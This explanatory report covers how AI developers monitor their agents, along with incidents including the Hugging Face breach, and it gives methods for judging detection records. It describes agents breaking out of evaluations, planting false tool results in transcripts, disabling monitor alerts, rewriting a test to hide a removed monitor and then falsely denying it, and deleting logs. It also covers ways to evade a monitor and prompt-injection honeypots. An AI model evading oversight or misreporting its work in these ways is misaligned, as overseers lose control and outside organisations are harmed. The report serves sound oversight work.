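Anthropic reads much of its internal traffic only in samples. Its February 2026 risk report covered automatic monitoring of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and a second report followed in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, gives the sampling rates for two monitors. One reads only the model's output, and the other also reads the prompt.

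| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

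The monitor that reads prompts eventually processes about half of the text from agent harnesses, probably because each request to a model usually includes the earlier conversation. One sampled request can therefore contain many previous steps.

Long runs are also more likely to enter the sample. If the system samples each request independently at 0.2%, the chance that at least one request is read is about 18% for a run with 100 requests (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), compared with 0.2% for a run with one. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

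A second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 runs a week to researchers for manual review. OpenAI had 1,000 moderate alerts over five months, or about 46 a week. These figures can't be used to compare misbehaviour at the two companies, because they monitor different shares of their traffic and OpenAI's figure includes many deliberate tests. At both companies, people read only a tiny part of what agents do.

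Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all agent use and can be disabled in simple ways. It left the details out of the public report to keep them out of search results and training data. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring rather than the whole system.

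GovAI notes that Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged staged attacks, but not how often those attacks passed the later filters and reached a person. It recommends that companies publish the share of attacks that reach a person, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time from attack to detection.

In August, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its most advanced models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It previously monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It has now added a program that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

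Anthropic also found that people reviewing flags on its training environments, the tasks on which it trains its models, had dismissed some correct flags as false positives. As a result, flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers of live alerts could make the same mistake.

Anthropic's monitoring of customers' traffic has produced some evidence that joining records helps detect attacks. Attackers have used stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. For this reason, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep none.

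### Searches of old records and selected cases

Anthropic has also searched large archives for particular problems. After discovering that filters for dangerous biological content had been off, it searched contractors' conversations with its models, which included about 133 million exchanges in the affected period. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the flagged transcripts came from deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in those 62.

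In another search, Anthropic examined 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet. It flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At ten minutes each, human reviewers would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read the flagged transcripts. Anthropic instead used its own models and tools that examine a model's internal workings.

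These searches have clear totals, but each looked for one kind of problem, and outsiders can't tell from either total how many cases the search missed. Anthropic publishes selected cases of deliberate misuse by customers. Its September threat report (Anthropic, 2026) describes some of the people and groups it caught abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that Anthropic can detect some misuse, but they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is or how much goes undetected.

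GovAI knew of no company besides OpenAI and Anthropic that had published information about this kind of monitoring of internal agents. Google and Meta did give METR non-public information for a pilot assessment, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. METR also had access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. This is an independent judgment about what the agents could do, not a count of what the companies' monitors found.

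### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

Outside researchers can study live use when programmers publish their sessions with coding agents. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 software projects for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They looked for misalignment, which they defined as a breakdown that becomes visible when the programmer corrects the agent or objects to its work. Their definition is much broader than scheming and includes ordinary misunderstandings.

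GPT-5.4 read each session and wrote a record of every breakdown it found, supported by quotations. The researchers had told it to include only well-supported cases. When they read 100 of its records, however, they found two recurring causes of false flags:

- The model applied its own idea of how an agent should behave, although the programmer had expressed no dissatisfaction. It might, for example, object that an agent had skipped a test that the programmer did not want.
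- The model blamed the agent without seeing the necessary context. It might accuse an agent of inventing a fact that was actually in a project file missing from the log.

The researchers then had GPT-5.4 check whether the quotations in each record really supported its claim. Only 16,118 of the 29,896 records (54%) passed.

To estimate precision, two experts reviewed 200 randomly chosen records that had passed the second check and judged 93% to be genuine (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%). If the second check had removed only false records, about half of the original records would have been genuine (0.54 × 0.93). Publishing the first count would have roughly doubled the apparent number of breakdowns.

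To estimate coverage, two people rated the results for 30 sessions on a scale from 0, for missing valid episodes, to 2, for capturing all of them. The average was 1.77. A session with one missing episode could get the same rating as a session with several, so this average does not mean that recall was 88%.

In 38% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent violated an explicit instruction, and in 23% it reported its own work inaccurately. In about 90% of episodes, the only harm was extra work for the programmer and lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly because an agent had exceeded an explicit limit on its authority, for example by deleting unsaved work. The count of eleven is uncertain because the model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

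The rate of breakdowns fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but instruction violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of those that occurred. Tang and colleagues caution that the agents, their tasks and the way people used the agents also changed during this period.

Tang and colleagues found about 0.8 episodes per session, compared with at most one moderate alert per 10,000 runs at OpenAI. These rates can't be compared directly, because Tang and colleagues counted anything a programmer objected to, while OpenAI counted only alerts above a certain severity. Tang and colleagues' method would also miss much hidden activity, since programmers can't object to what they don't notice, and it leaves out problems that programmers fixed themselves without comment.

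### AI agents at decoy servers

Decoy servers can record agents that no developer is monitoring, including agents built on models with published weights. However, ordinary scripts also attack internet servers constantly, so the operator of a decoy has to work out which visitors are AI agents.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), by Reworr and Volkov, describes a decoy that uses two tests to identify AI agents. The first test uses prompt injection, which places instructions to a language model in the decoy's replies. An AI agent may follow them, but an ordinary script cannot. The second test measures response time. In the researchers' own trials, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

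Neither test is sufficient alone. Most ordinary bots that attacked the decoys also responded within 1.7 seconds, so a quick reply suggests only that the visitor is a machine. A person can also follow the planted instructions, and the researchers suspected that one visitor who did so was human because the replies were slow. The best candidate for an AI agent is therefore a visitor that follows the instructions and replies quickly.

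In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight potential AI agents, or about one agent per million attempts. One script can make thousands of attempts, so this ratio doesn't measure the share of attackers that were AI agents. If the tests wrongly flagged one attempt in a million, they would produce about eight false detections. The real false-positive rate may well be lower, since a script is unlikely to follow written instructions by accident, but the researchers were right to call the agents "potential". The figure is from 2024, so it is a poor guide to how common such agents are now.

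A smaller test in April 2026 placed hidden text on an ordinary website, asking visiting agents to contact a certain address and name themselves. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) reports 59 requests to that address in 11 days, including 11 that were excluded because they came from the test's own setup. The remaining 48 may include several requests from the same agent. A request counted as full confirmation only if it included both the code for the planted text and a name for the agent, though the name was only self-reported.

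Planted instructions are becoming a less reliable way to detect agents because developers increasingly train models to resist them, as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) note in *Say Shibboleth*. An agent that ignores the instructions looks like an ordinary script, so the number of agents detected could fall while the real number rises. Some agents also disguise themselves. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), which tested ways to distinguish web agents from people and other bots, found that all the open-source agents it examined had features for avoiding detection.

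Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that identify agents without relying on planted instructions. A visitor has to provide information that helps identify it to get something such as a password. One decoy prompts the visitor to name its model when it connects, and then to write a short explanation with each request. The researchers compare these explanations with writing samples from known models.

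Other parts of the decoy help identify the visitor's harness. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model by replacing them with a masked value. If the visitor tries to log in with the masked value instead of the password the decoy supplied, it is probably using such a harness. The decoy can also delay a reply to measure the harness's timeout.

In controlled tests, this method identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. The agents' writing still helped identify the model when the researchers told them to give a false name. These figures apply only when the visitor uses one of the known models or harnesses. They do not measure how often the method would misidentify a person or an ordinary script as an AI agent among millions of real visitors.

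Records from the attacker's side can make an identification much more certain. Pasquini and colleagues cite a case in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model and harness from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally exposed.

Organizations that run their own agents near decoys also have to exclude harmless contacts. If a decoy appears in the list of tools that a company's coding agent reads at startup, the agent may connect to it in every session and cause a false alarm each time. A request for a particular file or password is stronger evidence than a request to see what the decoy offers, because it shows what the visitor wanted. Neither request shows whether the agent was acting on a person's orders.

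## Incidents that monitoring caught, missed or caught late

After an incident, investigators can often reconstruct what an agent did and compare it with the alerts and the staff's response to find where delays occurred, which a count of alerts cannot show. Delays can arise in four places, and one incident may involve several.

| Where the delay arose | What investigators find afterwards | What would probably have helped |
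|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded the activity | No record, or only an outsider's | More sensors |
| No monitor flagged it | A record but no alert | A monitor that read more of the records or judged them better |
| Someone misread the alert | An alert that a reviewer dismissed or rated too low | Better review |
| Someone understood the alert but did not act | A correct diagnosis while the run continued | Clear rules about who must stop a run |

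Most of the incidents below happened in training or evaluation, where developers often run models with fewer safeguards than in ordinary use. They are better evidence of how monitoring fails than of how often deployed agents misbehave.

### The Hugging Face breach and its alerts

The breach of July 2026 grew out of ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can exploit known software weaknesses. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents could install programs from an internal package store. They began leaving messages for one another there, as agents in earlier training runs had done. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026. Times are in UTC.

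| Date | Stage | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Training | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handle the July alert do not learn of the board |
| 27 June | Evaluation | A security tool detects a program probing other machines | Responders trace it to the evaluation and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
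| 5 July | Evaluation | An alert follows the failure of the package store under heavy agent activity | Responders find an intruder with administrator control, take the store offline and rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | Evaluation | Evaluations resume, and agents reach the internet and start a new message board | None |
| 11–13 July | Evaluation | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face stops the intrusion |
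| 16–17 July | After the breach | Hugging Face announces the breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Evaluation | At 12:03, a security tool flags unusual account activity linked to the package store | At 17:37, responders begin stopping the runs |
| 20–21 July | Investigation | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and then the public |

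Agents reached the internet through the package store on 26 May, and the internal team first noticed at around the same time. But the information did not reach the people responsible for security incidents, so the detection achieved very little.

The alert of 27 June is the clearest example of staff understanding an alert and not acting on it. It came less than a day after agents had gained administrator access to the package store. Responders correctly connected the activity with ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board. The run continued, and the agents kept using the store for another week, until it failed. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision. Agents produce a lot of suspicious activity in an evaluation where their task is to attack software, so the responders may have thought this activity was part of the task.

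On 5 July, the responders treated the problem as an ordinary security fault. They removed exposed credentials, blocked the known weakness and reported it to the company that makes the package store. The leaders still did not know about the message board, although two groups of their colleagues had already seen it. Rebuilding the store erased the board as a side effect. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight.

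For the next eleven and a half days, no OpenAI monitor flagged what the agents were doing, even though their messages were in the package store and their reasoning often described the plan openly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already running chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

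By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and the unusual account activity behind that day's alert came from this attack, not from anything involving Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the sensors.

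OpenAI's 26 August technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post published with it says they "should have".

### Hugging Face's own detection

Hugging Face noticed the break-in while it was happening and cut off the intruding agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert. In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents had detected and stopped the activity on their side. Hugging Face had already begun to reconstruct the attack with open-source models by the time the two companies compared findings.

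Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July was about protecting its own data. The connection was made on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced. The name of OpenAI's package store also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. The companies could therefore identify the attacker by combining their records, as a central monitor combines records from different runs.

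### What METR could check

The technical report is OpenAI's account of its own failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides a partial check on that account. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and the contents of the main message board.

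Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An internal research model accounted for around 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. The investigators also concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. OpenAI had first said that the agents were after test solutions.

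False alarms were probably not the main obstacle. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were between about 1% and 6% of the total. Even at the lower end, about half the alerts from a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have been correct. The real false-positive rate might have been higher, because agents that were properly doing the hacking they were assigned would also look suspicious.

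A developer that could read only some of the runs would also have had good reason to start with those on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 such tasks among ExploitGym's 898 (22%), and some were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason.

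The part of the package store that contained the message board had about 20 million files and directories by 20 July. About 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of shared files. From a sample of the rest, Wijk and colleagues estimated that over 90% related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use. Counting new entries might have been enough to detect a problem, without any monitor reading the contents.

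Some of the evidence was missing or false. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its virtual machine had restarted, and they did not record the time of each action. The investigators therefore estimated the times and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI could supply. Together, the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board.

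At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in placing false tool results in them. In one case, the result in the transcript contains a different word from the one the command should have printed. All the successful cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. However, the AI models that searched for tampering missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, so subtler tampering might have escaped notice.

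OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs or means only that the attempts didn't change entries already saved. A log can store false records without altering them, as happened when Dai and colleagues fed some into a hash-chained log.

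The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they meant to mislead people. The agents also didn't seem to be trying to falsify their chain of thought, so their reasoning was a better source than their tool results in this incident. An agent with a different aim might have falsified both.

Wijk and colleagues' investigation was brief and used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though some of the computing went on analysing messages and running experiments. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled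 them.

The agreement with OpenAI also limited what the investigators could confirm. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, detection or response. The size of the message board and the dates of the break-in have independent support, but the sequence of alerts and decisions inside OpenAI comes only from the company's own account.

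### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach. OpenAI has not said which action would have triggered the alert. Agents reached the internet about 76 hours before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. An alert on that first access to the internet would have given the team about three days' warning.

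Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and refused to join it, so the monitor would have had clear statements to find. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also tested a second safeguard, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, on a set of runs from the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run. But by then OpenAI had studied the incident and improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour.

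An earlier alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had stopped the runs. The responders on 27 June had an alert and a correct explanation two weeks before the breach, but it still happened. OpenAI has since tightened its rules for responding to severe alerts, including the 30-minute limit described earlier. It also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

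### Fifteen minutes to detect, hours to stop

After these changes, OpenAI detected a later incident far faster than it had in July. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot outside its permitted environment while trying to identify the author of a blog post. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI's monitoring detected this about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it within another three minutes.

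The run still continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. This time, most of the delay was in response rather than detection. If the alert was in the most severe class, responders took several times longer than the 30-minute limit. After the incident, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and said it would revise its procedures for intervening.

When OpenAI searched for similar cases, it found other agents that had reached outside services by the same route. The monitor had not always given these cases the severity OpenAI expected. The system or its reviewers had also sometimes misread an alert, assuming that an agent had failed to get outside because it did not obtain the information it sought. An agent that queries an outside service has left its environment even if the answer is useless. Reviewers can easily make this mistake when they look at the result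 of a task instead of the network record.

Mediafax reports that OpenAI responded by installing two independent blocks, either of which should prevent such access, and starting to add better detection of unusual traffic. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved.

### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases from internal coding work. They count as ordinary use because the agents were doing real jobs for its staff. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates them to 3 and 6 October. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) gives a detailed account and says OpenAI detected both on the day they happened.

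In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn feedback that employees had posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, into evaluation tasks. The researcher told it not to send messages, to prevent leaks. After the agent had processed 82 pieces of feedback, the monitor flagged the job for a check but could not save its reasons to a database, and the job stopped. The researcher told the agent to change where the reasons were stored and run the job again.

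The agent passed this repair to a "subagent", a second agent working under it. The subagent planned to keep the monitor's alerts, but the main agent decided that the instruction not to send messages also applied to alerts and told the subagent to turn them off. The monitor kept running and saved its reasons, but its alerts no longer reached the security team.

In this failure, the sensor recorded the activity and the monitor could still flag it, but nobody would have received the alert. The failure doesn't fit neatly into any of the four places where delays arise. A developer that checked only whether its monitor was running would have found nothing wrong. A better check would be to plant a harmless test event from time to time and confirm that someone receives the alert.

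In the second case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had to move a program's functions to new code, using existing code as a model. Another agent had warned it not to disable the monitor, even temporarily. But a subagent took the instructions as permission to remove the monitor's settings and its connection to the program. It also rewrote a test that checked that the monitor was present to check that it was absent.

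Mynavi News reports that Astra knew the new code left out the monitor and approved of the result. Its report on the finished work did not mention the change. When someone asked whether the monitor was still there, Astra replied that it had not removed the running monitor, a statement OpenAI calls false. This resembles the inaccurate work reports that Yang, He and colleagues found, except that here the omission concerned the safeguard itself. The report and the passing test would both have suggested to a reader that nothing was wrong.

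Neither case was rated P0, the severity level at which OpenAI's system automatically stops work. This may be because disabling a monitor, like other early warning signs, does no immediate damage.

OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. These may be more worrying than the two it described in detail, because what happened next may have gone unmonitored. They are also a reason to be cautious about the coverage OpenAI reported in March for its internal coding monitor, because agents have since shown that they can reduce coverage themselves.

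The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in both cases the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation", but suggests that the agents may have been too persistent, without any harmful intent. It is developing tests of whether its models have a wider tendency to evade monitoring. Reading an instruction too broadly seems to explain the first case better than the second, in which Astra had received an explicit warning and later gave a false answer.

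Ghaffary (2026) notes in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected. The company has changed its automatic review of coding agents so that the review can detect an attempt to disable monitoring and stop the work. It is also building a system that will end any job without the monitoring required for that type of work. The second measure matters more for jobs that start unmonitored, because there may be no agent action for the review to block.

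### Incidents that review or outsiders found

Some incidents were found only because somebody searched old records. In the Australian Medicare case, an agent entered the statistics portal on 18 June during OpenAI's training and evaluation work. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. OpenAI had held a record of the entry for 54 days without flagging it.

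The remaining 30 days were a delay in response. The agent's run had ended long before, so there was nothing to stop, but the portal's operator could not investigate or close the gap until it knew about the incident. OpenAI had informed Hugging Face the same day it connected its agents with that breach. Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed individuals' personal data, and that the portal did not handle medical records or payments. Those facts may explain why OpenAI treated the case as less urgent, but the operator was better placed to judge how urgent it was.

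On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers in its cybersecurity evaluations. A review of the runs established the cause, finding that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Wijk and colleagues cite AISI's report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

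The 10 runs also show why one alert should prompt a wider search. If each run had the same independent chance of about 8% of containing an unsanctioned action, a reviewer who checked five at random would have had about a 65% chance of finding none (0.918⁵), and could then easily have concluded that the original alert was harmless.

In another case, a moderator of the affected site noticed the activity before OpenAI said anything publicly. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's agents first wrote to a German wiki on 24 May and used its pages to exchange information. The moderator spotted the traffic in June and began deleting what the agents had written, and backup pages appeared in response. On 21 June, addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would. The agents stopped editing the next day.

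This timing suggests that someone at OpenAI knew about the activity by 21 June, nearly a month after it began and six days before the first ExploitGym alert. The company classified the activity as a research matter, which suggests that it arose in training or evaluation. OpenAI discussed the case publicly only after an outside report in September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement from the company saying that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in documents such as system cards. OpenAI used its security procedures for the Hugging Face incident because that incident had affected the security of OpenAI and others.

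The same division may explain why nobody escalated the message-board sighting in late May. Researchers who see an agent behave oddly in training have good reasons to study it and can learn more if the run continues, while a security team would want to know whether the agent can reach other people's systems. OpenAI's new procedures specify who must help respond to misalignment and who can decide to stop a run, so the response to such a sighting should no longer depend on which team sees it first.

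### The review that led to more than 100 notices

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began searching its older records for other unauthorised activity on outside systems, and found more cases as the search continued. On 28 July, it said that agents in the incident had used four accounts on four other services, and that it had found a few more accounts in other evaluations. In September, it said it had notified dozens of organisations. Mint later put the number of organisations at more than a hundred.

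OpenAI was reading records of past activity, so the total depended on how much it had read and what it searched for. This growth therefore does not mean that agents were behaving worse each month. The cases were already in the archive, but either no monitor had flagged them or no one had recognised that the affected organisation should know.

The number of notices is also different from the number of breaches. SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức* reports that, according to OpenAI, a notice does not necessarily mean an agent broke into the recipient's systems. The company sent the notices so that recipients could investigate possible problems. Mediafax describes examples ranging from using exposed passwords to getting past a paywall, so the total combines cases of very different severity.

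The recipients may be able to correct the count from their own server logs, which are independent of OpenAI's archive. But some of those logs may be incomplete. According to SGGP, the cybersecurity company Asymmetric Security reported on 1 October that OpenAI's agents had tried to remove traces of their activity after accessing government websites without authorisation. If an agent deleted an entry from a site's log, OpenAI's record of the command might be the only evidence left.

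### Disclosures and allegations in November

OpenAI decided which of these cases to publish and when. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events. OpenAI had promised a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment in training, evaluation and deployment, but Johnston argued that changing the law would be more durable.

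On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing. Inc. Russia reports that the complaint refers to at least 80 cyber incidents, most of them not previously public, and alleges that some involved employees' personal data. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It says it investigated the Hugging Face breach in detail and has strengthened its monitoring, and that all major developers face similar risks.

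The figure of 80 is an allegation, and subtracting it from the hundred or so notices would not give the number of unknown cases, because incidents and affected organisations do not correspond one to one. If the case proceeds, the court may obtain internal records showing when staff learned of each incident and what they did next. Those records could confirm or contradict OpenAI's account of its alerts, which METR's investigation was not allowed to examine.

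OpenAI has agreed to further outside assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will study whether selected models could work covertly against their developer and whether existing safeguards would detect it. The material it examines will include behaviour that monitors have flagged and records of how staff intervened. Inc. Russia adds that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

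## How to assess a detection record

A detection record is an account of what a monitoring system found over a period, even if it found nothing. Outside assessors such as METR can examine the system behind the record, but most readers have only the published numbers. The same number can come from very different situations.

### One count, several explanations

Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million runs in a year and its monitor finds 10 harmful ones. That number equals the number of harmful runs, multiplied by the share of them that the monitor reads, multiplied by the share of those that it flags. The values in each row of this table would produce about 10 detections.

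| Harmful runs | Share read | Share of those flagged | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 11% | 90% | 10 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 | 990 |

A rise in detections, like the one in Igloo White's truck counts, is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That number would rise if more people misused Claude, if Anthropic got better at catching them, or if banned users opened new accounts more often.

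Counts compiled from public reports also depend on who publishes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, warns that its counts do not estimate how often failures happen. One independent research site supplied the largest block of its records, and companies seldom report safeguards that worked. Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use would help, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that usage data rarely exist or are rarely public. It proposes combining partial sources. For example, a researcher could estimate how many people are exposed to fraud with cloned voices by combining census data on age with survey data on scams.

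A developer has better options because it has the runs themselves. It can read a random sample of the runs its monitor did not flag, plant harmful events and see who finds them, compare the monitor with another source of detections, or search old records again with better tools.

### Reading a random sample of unflagged runs

The most direct way to look for missed events is to pick unflagged runs at random and have people read them carefully. If a share *p* of the unflagged runs is harmful, the chance of reading *n* of them and finding nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large samples it is very close to

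*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which also gave the earlier limit on false-positive rates.

If people read 30,000 unflagged runs and none is harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 unflagged runs are harmful. In 10 million unflagged runs, the monitor could still have missed up to about 1,000 harmful ones. If it found 10 harmful runs in the same period, its recall could be anywhere from about 1% (10 of 1,010) to 100%. At ten minutes a run, this audit would take 5,000 hours. Lowering the limit to 10 missed runs would require reading three million runs, which would take 500,000 hours.

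Finding no damage in a small sample is much weaker evidence. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes repeated tests of agents on business tasks such as correcting the price in a contract. For tasks with no damage in 8 runs, the upper limit on the damage rate was still 37%, and for those with no damage in 16 runs, it was 21%. On another task, the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs (12.5%). If that is the true rate, a tester who ran the task only 8 times would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no damage (0.875⁸).

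The calculation assumes that the readers recognise every harmful run they read. If their detection rate were only 37%, like that of a panel of people in the log experiment by Dai and colleagues, the limit for the 30,000-run audit would rise from 1,000 missed runs to about 2,700. An audit also can't find anything in runs that left no record.

A developer can make better use of its readers' time by sampling some groups of runs more heavily. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged runs scored just below the alert threshold. If readers check a sample of 3,000 of these and find nothing, the group probably contains no more than about 100 misses. The other 9.9 million runs still need a separate sample, because an agent that hides its activity well may get a very low score.

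### Planting known events

In a seeded test, the developer plants harmful-looking but safe events in ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers. This tests the whole chain from sensor to response, not just the monitor. Suppose the developer plants 50 events. The monitor flags 42, a later filter passes on 36 of those, and reviewers escalate 30. Recall for the whole chain is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%, and the developer can see how many events each stage lost. Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted events to keep them out of the published count of real ones.

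The test also measures detection delay, which is easy to misreport when some events are missed. Suppose reviewers escalated 30 of the 50 planted events, with a median delay of 20 minutes. The other 20 have no delay because nobody found them, so the median excludes them. The time it took to detect half of all the planted events is the delay of the 25th-fastest detection, which might be three hours.

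Where the developer plants the events matters too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) discusses assessments in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. In one of its examples, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so that the traffic was much less likely to be monitored. The system also missed all calls to subagents. A tester could have found both problems by having a real agent carry out the planted task, but would have missed them by handing finished transcripts directly to the monitor.

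The main weakness of seeded tests is that their results hold only for events like those planted. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested its monitoring of model training on known reward hacks, which are ways for a model to earn a reward without doing the task properly. The monitoring reliably detected about 90% of them. Anthropic then had a model rewrite the detected hacks several times while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the tested hacks fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, but a reader who saw only one of the two results would get a misleading impression of the monitoring.

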